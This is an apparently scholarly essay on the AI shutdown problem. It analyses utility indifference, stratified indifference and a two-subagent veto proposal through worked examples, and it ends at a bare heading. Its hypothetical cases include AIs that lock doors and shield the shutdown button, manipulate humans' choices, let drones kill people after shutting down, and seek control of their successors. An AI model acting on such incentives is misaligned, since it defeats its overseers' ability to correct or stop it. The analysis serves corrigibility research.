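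The theorem covers the situation after the outcome of X is settled. If X is certain to happen whatever the agent does, the agent follows a policy that maximises R₁. If X is certain not to happen, it follows a policy that maximises R₀. Under the theorem's conditions, when X is certain to happen, the probability of Y₀ must be zero, so the probability of Y₁ must be positive. Because Y₁ is independent of R₁, the expected reward is the probability of Y₁ multiplied by the expected value of R₁. The agent can't change the probability of Y₁, so it maximises the expected value of R₁.

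Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to the robot that gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. The human who makes the spot checks also corrects any wrong wristbands. Under the new reward, the robot gains 1 for serving a checked adult, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and gets 0 for serving anyone else.

At the bar, the robot usually can't tell whom the human has checked. But it knows that any checked customer wearing a wristband is an adult, because the human would have removed a minor's wristband. It therefore serves customers with wristbands and refuses those without. At the door, giving out an extra wristband no longer increases income, because only a customer's age determines whether they have a wristband after a check. If a customer looks underage, the robot's average penalty is 2/300 for giving a wristband and 1/300 for refusing, so it refuses.

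The theorem does not cover Taylor's two problems. Before X is settled, the agent works towards a mixture of the two rewards, and the theorem does not limit what it may do to people in the meantime. The independence condition also excludes, by assumption, the situations she worried about. If a jammed button leads to bombs, whether the button jams affects how much u the agent can get. The average result of the bookmaker's bet likewise depends on whether a hidden mechanism has acted.

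### Intervening on the wish to press

The second problem arises because people want to press a button that doesn't work. *Stop button*, a forum post from 2021, avoids this by intervening on the human's wish to press the button instead of on the button itself. Let B equal 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the AI's ordinary utility function. The AI maximises the expected value of

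B_s + V_f,

where B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if nobody tried.

When the AI evaluates V_f, it assumes that nobody wants to press the button, so nobody gets frustrated and resorts to bombs. When it evaluates B_s, it does better if people can reach the button and the button works. This gives it a reason to keep the button available, which it lacked when the intervention was on the button itself. It also has a reason not to press the button unprompted, because that would lower V_f.

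The post lists several flaws. The AI might build an elaborate system to watch for any sign that people want to press the button. It might keep people alive in terrible conditions, because dead people can't express a wish to shut it down. It also has no reason to make sure its earlier plans stop when it does. In one scenario, the AI shuts down on request but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms of its utility are still high.

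Nate Soares of MIRI objected that real wishes have causes, which the AI can observe. He imagined an AI that has become pessimistic about V and wants the easy utility of 1 for shutting down. It considers frightening people into pressing the button, but sees no benefit, because its utility depends on what would happen if something outside the world set their wish. The next day, it starts building a device to kill everyone. People see this and want to shut it down, but it locks the doors and shields the button, because its own actions caused their wish and it therefore has no evidence that anything outside the world did. Soares could not see how the AI would treat a real wish as a reason to shut down without also having a reason to produce or prevent such wishes.

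The author replied that developers would train the AI in a model of the world where they make simulated people want to stop it in some runs and never want to in others. In the first kind of run, they let the AI carry out its plans, including any that would provoke real opposition, and then make people want to stop it. If the AI has locked the doors, it scores badly. The AI can't directly sense whether an outside intervention produced people's wish, so it should learn to let them reach the button in either case. It should not learn to frighten people, because frightening them would never change what they want in training.

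Soares did not think that this behaviour would carry over to the real world. A capable AI would understand that people normally react to what they see, and would notice that the people in its training did not. People in the real world would react, so the AI could conclude that its training was over. The author thought a neural network might be able to learn a specific exception for people's reactions to the AI, but admitted underestimating the problem.

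After several revisions, Soares arrived at a version he could not immediately break. The AI is certain that a random variable, independent of its behaviour, determines how much people want to shut it down at each moment. Its utility is B if that desire ever passes a fixed threshold and V otherwise. He thought this made some progress, because the AI would see no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes. The author still thought it would fail, because a desire that can keep changing randomly forever will almost certainly pass the threshold eventually, so the AI would just press the button.

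The problem of bad bets also returns. Soares noted that someone could take the AI's money by betting on whether people will want to shut it down once it starts acting in a frightening way. In the author's example, the AI is offered $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. The AI would accept because it would think its behaviour could not affect the risk of a shutdown.

### Two subagents with a veto

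Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, use the causal counterfactual without fixed weights. Their AI contains two subagents. One maximises u, assuming the button will stay unpressed, and the other maximises v, the shutdown function, assuming the button will be pressed. Both treat the button's state as independent of everything else. The AI acts once before the button's state is settled and once after. Each time, it takes a default action unless both subagents agree on something else.

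Because each subagent is certain of a different outcome, each agrees to hand over complete control if it turns out to be wrong. The AI then follows the right utility function once the button's state is settled. Before that, the veto protects the option of switching. For example, the second subagent would block a plan to create a new AI that maximises only u if it would be worse for v than the default. To allow a press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add a subagent for each time at which the button might first be pressed.

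One commenter worried that the veto would also block useful investments. Suppose the default action gives u a value of 0 at every step, while investing gives −1 at the first step and 10 at each later step. The second subagent is certain that shutdown will follow the first step, so it may count only the −1. The reply was that the subagents have different utility functions, and an action that lowers u need not lower v.

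Another commenter described a plan that both subagents seemed to prefer, using three equally likely scenarios. In the first, the button is pressed, and in the second it isn't. Both u and v are 0 in these two scenarios. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, u is 6 and v is −6. If the AI presses the button in the third scenario, u averages 0 across the scenarios without a press, and v averages −3 across those with one. If it doesn't press, u averages 3 and v averages 0, so both subagents would agree not to press.

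But these figures come from conditioning on the button. If each subagent instead sets the button's state in all three scenarios, u averages 2 and v averages −2 whatever the AI plans to do in the third. Neither subagent then has a reason to manipulate the button, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

The distinction also matters in an earlier compensation rule from MIRI, which another commenter mentions under *A shutdown problem proposal*. The AI's reward is the utility function for the button's actual state, plus the expected value of the other function if an intervention set the button the other way. In the lottery, this rule makes the default and both ways of forcing the choice worth 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65, but tying the choice to the draw is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.55) + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.695. The AI still has an incentive to interfere because only the second part of the reward uses an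 intervention.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, the AI can still make bad bets. It would bet that the state of the button is independent of whether a human presses it. They suggest adding a third subagent that uses accurate probabilities and only tries to make money from the AI's internal bets. This might correct the AI's beliefs about the button, but they don't know whether it would also restore the AI's incentive to influence the button.

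The AI also has no reason to keep the button within people's reach. The commenter who withdrew the earlier objection expected both subagents to prefer a button in a secure vault, surrounded by sensors and far from any humans who might interfere with the reading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators. Carey and Everitt find a related gap in Taylor's method: an agent has reasons to prepare for a shutdown instruction and to avoid building subagents that would resist one, but no reason to ensure that the human giving the instruction is properly informed.

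## How is the distribution over non-descendants built, and what does it do to the value of each action?

Armstrong's stratified indifference conditions on the human's choice under the default action ∅, rather than under the action being evaluated. The agent works out what it could infer about the world if it did nothing and the human chose u. It keeps only the inferences about variables it can't influence, and uses them to calculate what each of its available actions would achieve. The agent can no longer make a lucky draw seem likely by tying the human's choice to it, because it draws no conclusions from choices it has arranged. Unlike the causal counterfactual, this method also preserves the connection between the choice and its usual causes, such as the human's preferences.

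### The construction

As before, N stands for all the non-descendants of A. To evaluate an action a, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Set A = ∅, so that the causal net describes a world in which the agent takes the default action.
2. Condition on H = u. This can change the probability of anything connected with the choice, including its causes.
3. Keep the resulting probabilities for N, and discard those for the descendants of A, including H itself. What remains is the distribution P_∅,u.
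4. Set A = a, and use the net to work out the descendants of A again, with N distributed according to P_∅,u.
5. Calculate the average value of u. This is E_∅,u(u | a).

The agent then does the same with H = v, which gives P_∅,v and E_∅,v(v | a). In symbols, the distribution and the expectation for u are

P_∅,u(N = n) = P(N = n | do(A = ∅), H = u),

E_∅,u(u | a) = Σₙ P_∅,u(N = n)·E[u | do(A = a), N = n],

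where the sum runs over all the possible states n of the non-descendants. The stratified expected utility of the action combines the two expectations:

E_s(a) = P(I_u = 1 | ∅)·E_∅,u(u | a) + P(I_v = 1 | ∅)·E_∅,v(v | a).

P(I_u = 1 | ∅) is the probability that the human picks u if the agent takes the default action. It is the same for every action the agent evaluates, so the agent can't gain by changing how likely the human is to pick u. E_∅,u(u | a) is the average value of u if the agent does a in worlds where the human would have picked u by default. The ∅ in the subscript means that the agent's information about the background comes from the default case, even though the agent does a.

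In step 4, the agent still works out the choice that the human really makes after a, since that choice is one of the descendants. The choice can affect the value of u because it determines what the agent's successor will try to achieve, but it doesn't determine whether the agent counts u or v.

The agent has to discard H because the human may choose differently after a. If it kept H = u while evaluating a plan to force v, it would be assuming incompatible values for the same choice. But the agent can retain what it learned from the choice only if any randomness in the choice comes from background variables. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong therefore assumes that the variables between the agent's action and the final utility function are deterministic functions of their parents. He found in *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* that without this assumption, the probabilities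 in the net don't determine what the human would have chosen after a different action.

### The utility function on a piece of paper

Armstrong explains the method with an AI whose utility function is written on a piece of paper. People have already written either u or v on it, and the AI will look at the paper in an hour to find out which function to maximise. Let W₀ be the function written there now and W₁ the function written there in an hour. The AI can overwrite the paper in the meantime, and it will maximise W₁ however it got there.

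For example, suppose that W₀ is equally likely to be u or v. If the AI ends up maximising u, it can raise u to 2, and v will be 0. If it ends up maximising v, it can raise v to 10, and u will be 0. An ordinary maximiser of W gets an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 if it leaves the paper alone and 10 if it writes v on the paper, so it writes v.

The stratified agent first assumes that it does nothing. W₁ is then a copy of W₀, so conditioning on W₁ = u implies that u is written on the paper now. The agent discards W₁, because it is a descendant of the AI's action, and keeps the non-descendant W₀. Under P_∅,u, u is therefore currently written on the paper with probability 1.

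The agent then considers writing v over it. After an hour the AI would read v and maximise v, which would leave u at 0, and the agent still judges this case by u. If the paper says v at the moment, overwriting it with v changes nothing, and v reaches 10. The stratified value of writing v is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5,

compared with 6 for leaving the paper alone. Writing u is worth only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. In this example, Armstrong notes, E_∅,u(u | a) is the same as the ordinary expectation of u given the action a and W₀ = u.

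The agent may still want to read the paper early, since reading it doesn't change W₀ and a head start could be useful. If knowing the function an hour sooner let the agent score 1 higher on whichever function is written on the paper, reading early would raise the stratified value from 6 to 7.

The method doesn't require the designers to pick out W₀ in advance. Suppose the people will revise the paper in half an hour, whatever the AI does, and that their revision won't depend on what they wrote originally. Under ∅, W₁ is then a copy of the revision. Conditioning on W₁ = u makes it certain that the revision will be u and leaves the probabilities for W₀ unchanged. The agent therefore judges its actions by the revision alone.

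A commenter proposed a shorter rule that uses W₀ directly:

P(W₀ = u)·E[u | do(A = a), W₀ = u] + P(W₀ = v)·E[v | do(A = a), W₀ = v].

This gives the right answer when W₀ determines the choice. Armstrong replied that the AI can tell that W₀ matters only because W₀ determines W₁ under the default action, ∅. After some other action, the people's revision might determine W₁, and after an overwriting, neither W₀ nor the revision would. The AI therefore needs the default action to find out which variables to keep.

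The same commenter suggested bringing ∅ back in another way, by replacing W₀ with W₁ and taking only the weights from the default action:

P(W₁ = u | do(A = ∅))·E[u | do(A = a), W₁ = u] + the same for v.

An AI with this rule wouldn't behave well, though the commenter expected it to. The rule is the evidential counterfactual with weights taken from ∅, so it assigns 0.75 to the plan of tying the choice to a lottery ticket. To behave well, the agent must take both the weights and its information about the background from the default action.

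The agent never has to take the default action itself. Armstrong generally thinks of ∅ as the AI turning itself off and doing nothing, but he also considers a terrible default in which the AI takes people apart to learn their preferences. If it is fairly clear that those preferences would condemn taking people apart, the AI will leave them intact and try to deduce what it would have found. Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the idea to a default policy, so the agent's reward depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had always followed that policy.

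### Two actions in one calculation

Jessica Taylor had trouble with the construction when Armstrong presented it in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. P_∅,u leaves out everything downstream of A. She assumed that u is downstream of A, so she didn't see how the agent could use P_∅,u to calculate an expectation of u. She also asked how the agent could condition on the action a after setting the action to ∅.

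Armstrong answered that the human's choice of u is downstream of A, but u itself is just a utility function, so the agent can estimate its value whether or not the human chooses it. The agent first sets A to ∅ and assumes a choice, which changes the probabilities of the non-descendants. It then sets A = a and uses those probabilities to deduce what happens elsewhere in the graph.

His answer about u is incomplete. A utility function doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the score it gives the world does, and the agent has to predict that score. Taylor was right that the score is a descendant of A. The construction still works because P_∅,u describes the background and doesn't need to include the score, which the agent calculates from the background and the action a.

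His answer about the two actions follows the usual treatment of counterfactuals in structural causal models, which, like the gas grill model, are built from equations and exogenous variables. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes the standard procedure in three steps. "Abduction" uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables, "action" modifies the model by an intervention, and "prediction" computes the result from the modified model and the updated probabilities.

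They illustrate this with three equations:

- X = U_X
- Y = X + U_Y
- Z = X + Y + U_Z

Suppose X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2. The exogenous variables U_X, U_Y and U_Z must then be 1, 1 and −1. To find what would have happened if Y had been 3, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 3 and keep the exogenous values. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The two values of Y don't contradict each other, because Y = 2 is used only to infer the exogenous values and Y = 3 only to predict what follows from them.

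The stratified calculation treats ∅ and a in the same way. The exogenous variables determine both what the human would choose under ∅ and what would happen under a, so it makes sense to speak of the probability that the human would choose u under ∅ and that u would reach a certain value under a. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the general point that such joint probabilities are well defined even when the two settings are incompatible. However, nobody can measure both results at once, and they note that some people consider such statements fundamentally unscientific.

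In the example with Y, someone who asks what would have happened if Y had been 3 has already seen that Y was 2. But the stratified agent hasn't seen the human choose u after ∅, and never will if it takes a different action, so it works through both possible choices and weights each by its probability under ∅.

Medical statisticians use a similar device. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on measurements that can stand in for the outcome of interest in a clinical trial, describes a proposal by Frangakis and Rubin to group patients by the values such a measurement would take with and without the treatment. The treatment can't change a patient's group, so the group works like a fact recorded before the trial. Armstrong's agent needs only one of the hypothetical values, the choice the human would make under ∅. This default choice, H_∅, is likewise the same whatever the agent does.

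### The four actions in the lottery

In the lottery, H_∅, the human's choice under ∅, is u or v with probability one half each and is independent of the draw. Conditioning on either choice therefore leaves the ticket's probability of winning at 0.1, so the draw has the same probabilities under P_∅,u and P_∅,v.

This leaves four background states, one for each combination of the default choice and the draw. After a win, the successor raises its own function to 1. Any function it doesn't raise keeps its value, which is 0 for u and 0.5 for v. The table gives the final value of the function the human would have chosen under ∅.

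| Background state | Probability | ∅ | Force u | Force v | u if and only if the ticket wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose u, ticket wins | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Would choose u, ticket loses | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Would choose v, ticket wins | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Would choose v, ticket loses | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **E_s** | | **0.325** | **0.30** | **0.275** | **0.30** |

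Each total is the average of its column, weighted by the state probabilities. For forcing v, the total is 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275. The formula for E_s gives the same result. When the agent forces v, E_∅,u(u | a) is 0 and E_∅,v(v | a) is 0.55, and adding half of each gives 0.275.

Doing nothing is now the highest-valued action. Forcing v has the lowest value, although an ordinary maximiser of W ranked it joint first. The plan that scored 0.75 under fixed weights is now worth less than the default.

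Armstrong traces the loss from that plan to what the successor does later. Tying the choice to the draw changes the successor's goal in two of the four states. If the human would have chosen u and the ticket loses, the successor maximises v instead of u. This makes no difference, because without the prize money it can't improve either function. If the human would have chosen v and the ticket wins, the successor maximises u instead of v and spends the money on raising u to 1. The agent judges this state by v, which stays at 0.5 when it could have been 1. The state has probability 0.05, so the loss is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

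Forcing u lowers the expected value by 0.025 for the same reason. Forcing v lowers it by twice as much because of the case where the human would have chosen u and the ticket wins. In that case the successor spends the money on v, and u ends at 0 when it could have been 1.

If the agent could bind its successor to the default choice, these losses would disappear. The successor would pursue u wherever H_∅ = u and v wherever H_∅ = v, regardless of what the human actually said. Every column of the table would then contain the same four values as the ∅ column, and all four actions would be worth 0.325. Armstrong describes the agent as indifferent to the real probability that the human picks u, as long as it can control the behaviour of its future copy. Because the agent wants to control its successor, it is not reflectively stable.

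Without that control, the agent is not strictly indifferent to the choice and tends to prefer not interfering with it. The reason applies beyond the lottery. Suppose an action affects only the human's choice. Wherever the choice changes, the successor pursues a different function from the one the agent uses to judge the result. A successor that pursues u can expect to achieve at least as much u as one that pursues v, if both have the same information and options. Such interference may therefore lower the stratified value but can't raise it. An exception is possible if the altered choice gives the successor useful information, for example by revealing a draw that it couldn't otherwise see.

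The stratified agent's preference for not interfering can be very slight. If the ticket wins with probability r, the default is worth 0.25 + 0.75r and tying the choice to the draw is worth 0.25 + 0.5r, so the agent loses 0.25r by interfering. With a one-in-a-million ticket, that loss is almost zero. Armstrong's translation method, which shifts the successor's weights to cancel any bias, gave the agent a gain of exactly 0.25r, as long as r was at most one half.

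A small practical advantage can then outweigh the loss. Suppose that, in the original lottery, waiting for the human to decide reduces the final value of either function by 0.03, and that forcing a choice avoids the wait. Doing nothing is then worth 0.295 and forcing u is worth 0.30, so the agent forces u. It gains nothing from changing the choice itself, but it also doesn't value the human's freedom to choose, so it will override the choice if doing so saves enough time or money.

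### How probability flows between the choices

Armstrong describes the difference between stratification and fixed weights as a matter of where probability "flows". Under ∅, the human picks u with probability 0.5, made up of 0.05 in which the ticket wins and 0.45 in which it loses. The choice of v has the same make-up. When the agent ties the choice to the draw, probability moves in both directions:

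- The 0.45 in which the human would have chosen u and the ticket loses flows from u to v.
- The 0.05 in which the human would have chosen v and the ticket wins flows from v to u.

The net flow is 0.40 from u to v, which takes the probability of u from 0.5 down to 0.1.

Fixed weights restore the total for u to 0.5 but do not depend on which cases moved. Only cases with a winning ticket are still under u, and the losing cases that used to belong to u stay under v. Armstrong wanted to undo each flow separately. In the stratified calculation, the 0.45 that moved to v is judged by u again, and the 0.05 that moved to u is judged by v again.

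A reader of *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* thought Armstrong had the net flow backwards. The reader took the plan to be a milder one, in which the agent forces u after a win but leaves the human free after a loss. Then the only flow is the 0.05 from v to u, which raises the probability of u to 0.55. The milder plan also has a stratified value of 0.30. The two plans move the total probability of u in opposite directions and by very different amounts, but they have the same effect in the only state where the successor's goal affects the result.

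Armstrong had first thought of separating the cases by events such as the outcome of the lottery, but it wasn't clear to him which events the agent should use. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, he separated them by the final values of u and v under the default action. The lottery has three such pairs of values:

| Final (u, v) under ∅ | Probability | Probability that the human chose u | Final (u, v) if the choice is tied to the draw |
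|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 1 | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0 | (1, 0.5) |

The agent follows each pair to the values it would have under the new action, and weights those values by the probability in the third column. The result is

0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.30,

which agrees with the later method. (The general formula in the text has a minus sign between the terms for u and v, but the worked example has a plus, which must be what Armstrong intended.)

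The two versions can disagree, however, because the older one groups together all the cases with the same final values. After a loss, u is 0 and v is 0.5 whether the human would have chosen u or v. If the agent can learn which function the human would have chosen and, after a loss, set that function to 1 and the other to 0, the losing cases should contribute 0.9 to the action's value. The older version counts only 0.45, because it gives u and v equal weight throughout the group. The later version avoids this error by conditioning on the choice itself.

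### The same result by another route

Under the plan that ties the choice to the draw, the human picks u with probability 0.1, u is worth 1 when chosen, and v is worth 0.5 when chosen. Armstrong had no objection to this situation, only to how the agent reached it. To show this, he imagined an action that sets u to 1 and v to 0.5 in every case. It also reduces the probability that the human picks u to 0.1, but through a process unrelated to the draw.

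The probabilities and utilities are the same as before, and expected W is again 0.55. But the stratified value is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The agent strongly prefers this action to the default, although it was against tying the choice to the draw. The evidential counterfactual assigns the same value to the lottery plan, but for a different reason. Here the action raises u to 1 in every world where the human would have chosen u. In the lottery plan, u reaches 1 in only a tenth of those worlds, the ones where the ticket wins. The expectation of u given that the human actually chooses u is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

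The example assumes that the action causes the drop in the probability of u. Armstrong first describes the probability as falling through a "completely separate and independent process", which could suggest otherwise. If the probability would have dropped even under ∅, the default weights would be 0.1 and 0.9, and the action would be worth 0.55.

Another of Armstrong's examples, from *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, involves two events, E and F, each with probability one half. The human chooses u if E happens and v if it doesn't. If F happens, u is 0 and v is 1, and if F doesn't happen, u is 1 and v is 0. Under ∅, either both events happen or neither does, so the human always chooses the function whose value is 0. The agent can take an action that makes exactly one of them happen, and then the human always chooses the function whose value is 1.

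The stratified value of this action depends on which event the agent changes. Armstrong assumed that E happens first and that the agent changes only F. The human then makes the same choice as they would have by default, but the chosen function is worth 1 instead of 0, so the stratified value rises from 0 to 1.

Now suppose that F happens first and that the agent changes E. If F happens, the human would have chosen u by default. After the agent's action the human chooses v, which is worth 1, but the agent still judges the case by u, which is worth 0. The case without F is the same with u and v swapped, so the action is worth 0, no more than doing nothing. E and F end up with the same joint probabilities in both versions, and an ordinary maximiser of W would value both at 1. The stratified agent gains value by changing what the functions are worth, but not by changing which one the human picks.

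Armstrong found it odd that a supposedly indifferent agent would prefer the action so strongly in the first version. He also thought the action was sensible, because it amounts to waiting until the choice is clear and then maximising the chosen function. Under the causal counterfactual, the agent values both the action and the default at 0.5, because setting H from outside carries no information about E, so the agent can't tell which value F ought to have.

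The stratified agent also refuses the bookmaker's bet on whether the human's choice will match the human's preference, because the choice carries information about the preference. Under ∅ the human always chooses the preferred function, so conditioning on a choice of u makes it certain that the human prefers u. Accepting the bet doesn't affect the preference or the choice, and the agent correctly predicts that they will match and that it would lose 0.1 by accepting. It values accepting at 0.225 and refusing at 0.325.

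## Is the result still a causal expected utility?

E_s(a) is an ordinary causal expected utility, but for a different utility function from W. The agent therefore needs no new decision theory, even though stratified indifference uses two different settings of the same action and conditions on a choice that the human may never make. The agent has accurate beliefs about the background and an unusual goal.

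### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential and causal decision theory both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities, as in the case of Cheryl's banana. If n ranges over the possible states of the non-descendants of A, the two values of an action a are

evidential value = Σₙ P(n | a)·E[W | a, n],

causal value = Σₙ P(n)·E[W | do(a), n].

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) writes the theories in almost the same way, with a hidden state in place of n. Since n includes all the parents of A, the expectation of W is the same in both formulas. The only difference is that the evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the background.

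The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The evidential value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent assigns some probability q to the million being there, and its decision can't affect q. One box is worth $1,000,000q and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

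Philosophers disagree about which answer is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. They also point out that the predictor needn't be very accurate. With these payoffs, the evidential agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

### States that the act cannot affect

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, Gibbard and Harper (1981) ask what would happen if the agent performed each act, and weight each outcome by the probability that it would follow.

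This works only if there is a fact about which outcome would follow. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero. The bet's value is then zero, even though anyone who takes it will lose at least $99.

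David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), used a more general method. He divided the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies the chances of the outcomes for every available act. The agent works out the value of an act under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that hypothesis. Brian Skyrms had proposed a similar calculation in 1980, using states of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence.

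Gallow shows that the two methods agree even if one divides the possibilities more finely than the other, as long as each state, together with the act, determines the chances of the outcomes and the agent has no inside information about which outcome will occur.

The four background states in the lottery are dependency hypotheses of this kind. For example, in the state where the human would choose u by default and the ticket wins, u reaches 1 if the agent does nothing and stays at 0 if it forces v. The agent doesn't know which state it is in, but no action can change the state.

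In a causal graph, the non-descendants of A can serve as the factors outside the agent's influence. The expected utility of setting A to a is

E[W | do(a)] = Σₙ P(n | do(a))·E[W | do(a), n].

Since intervening on A doesn't change the distribution of its non-descendants, P(n | do(a)) equals P(n), which gives the causal formula.

### The changed utility function

Write u_h for the utility function that the choice h names, so that u_h is u if the human picks u and v if the human picks v. Let ∅ after the bar stand for do(A = ∅). The definition of the stratified value is then

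E_s(a) = Σ_h P(h | ∅)·Σₙ P(n | ∅, h)·E[u_h | do(a), n].

The two probabilities multiply to give the joint probability of n and h under the default action, which can also be split in the other order:

P(h | ∅)·P(n | ∅, h) = P(n, h | ∅) = P(n | ∅)·P(h | ∅, n).

The default action is itself an intervention on A, so P(n | ∅) = P(n). Substituting this and collecting the terms for each n gives

E_s(a) = Σₙ P(n)·E[ Σ_h P(h | ∅, n)·u_h | do(a), n ].

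The weights P(h | ∅, n) can go inside the expectation because they are constants once n is given. The result is the causal formula with W replaced by

W′ = Σ_h P(h | ∅, n)·u_h.

Armstrong puts all the randomness in exogenous variables, which are non-descendants of A. The state n then determines what the human would choose under ∅, so one of the weights is 1 and the other is 0. W′ is u if H_∅ = u and v if H_∅ = v. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong writes that the AI should "in a sense" maximise this function, though he doesn't derive it. A commenter there pictures the true utility function as a variable with no parents, which the agent can learn about but can't influence.

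The derivation also shows why the agent must discard the descendants of A after conditioning on the choice. If n included a variable that the action affects, P(n | ∅) could differ from P(n | do(a)). The agent would then evaluate a using beliefs that are accurate only if it does nothing.

In the lottery, for example, forcing v has an expected W of 0.55 but a stratified value of 0.275. The background states have the same probabilities in both calculations, but W counts v in all of them, whereas W′ counts u in the states where the human would have chosen u by default, and u stays at 0.

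The utility function W′ depends on what someone would have done. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson argue that people's preferences often have this feature, because what could have happened affects how desirable the actual outcome is. They extend a standard decision theory to cover such preferences. Armstrong's agent doesn't need the extension, because H_∅ is a function of the exogenous variables, so a complete description of the world in the causal model determines the value of W′.

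### How the agent bets

Suppose a bet adds the same amount g(n) to both u and v, where the amount depends on some fact about the background. The bet then adds g(n) to W′ whichever function the human would have chosen. If the bet has no other effects, it changes the stratified value by Σₙ P(n)·g(n), which is its true expected payoff.

For example, suppose the agent in the lottery can make a side bet that adds 0.3 to both functions if the ticket wins and subtracts 0.1 if it loses. The expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06, so the stratified agent refuses the bet, even if it has tied the human's choice to the draw.

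An agent with fixed weights would accept the bet in that case. The human picks u only after a win and v only after a loss, and each choice has a weight of one half, so the agent values it at 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

A bet that affects only one of the functions is different. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and that by default the human will choose u if it rains and v if it doesn't. A bet adds 1 to u if it rains and subtracts 0.5 from u if it stays dry. The expected change in u is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. The agent still believes the chance of rain is 30%, but it values the bet at 0.3 because it doesn't care about u on dry days. A person would bet the same way with a currency they could spend only when it rained.

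The real probability that the human picks u doesn't appear in the formula for W′. Armstrong calls the result "a kind of counterfactual agent" in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. The agent maximises W′ but its successor maximises W, so the agent still has an incentive to control its successor. This conflict would disappear if the successor also maximised W′.

### Inherited objections

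Since the stratified agent is a causal agent, objections to causal decision theory apply to it too. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a choice between two bets on a proposition P:

| Bet | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Let P be the claim that the past caused the agent to take Bet 2. If the agent takes Bet 1, P is false and the agent loses $1, whereas if it takes Bet 2, P is true and the agent wins $1. But the agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so a causal agent takes Bet 1 and loses $1. If the payoffs count equally towards u and v, the stratified agent does the same.

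Fusco (2023) defends the causal theory against a related dilemma about deterministic laws, posed by Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga. Her reply draws on the role of laws as predictors and on how an agent's assessment of its options can depend on what it decides.

An evidential agent could also maximise W′, using P(n | a) in place of P(n), but it might then have a reason to produce evidence about the human's default choice. Suppose the AI whose utility function is on a piece of paper can score 2 if the function is u and 10 if it is v, and must file a report in the morning or the afternoon. The filing time affects nothing else. The programmers who wrote v tend to build agents that file in the afternoon, so filing in the afternoon raises the probability of v from 0.5 to 0.8, and filing in the morning lowers it to 0.2.

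For the evidential agent, filing in the afternoon is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and filing in the morning is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so it files in the afternoon, although this can't change the paper. For the causal agent, both times are worth 6. Stratification removes the incentive to influence the choice, but an evidential agent can still have an incentive to act as if the choice had already gone the way it prefers.

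Chris Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that an agent should treat its options as interventions, so that conditioning on them gives the causal theory's answers. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that this can fail if the agent already has evidence about an effect of its action. In his example, an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition both cause low birthweight, and the genetic condition is more dangerous. Given the oracle's prediction, the genetic condition is less likely if she takes up smoking, even though smoking can't prevent it.

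Such evidence would also interfere with stratification. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster tells the AI that the paper will say v in an hour. If the AI does nothing, the paper must already say v. If the AI writes v on it, the forecast will come true whatever the paper says now, so the original function is still equally likely to be u or v.

The stratified agent gets its beliefs about the background from ∅, so it becomes certain that the paper already says v. It then values overwriting the paper with v at 10, the same as leaving it alone. Without the forecast, it values overwriting at 5 and leaving the paper alone at 6. So the forecast removes the agent's reason not to overwrite the paper, even though the paper may well say u. The derivation of W′ fails here because P(n | do(a)) depends on a once the agent takes the forecast into account.

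### A human who reads the agent's program

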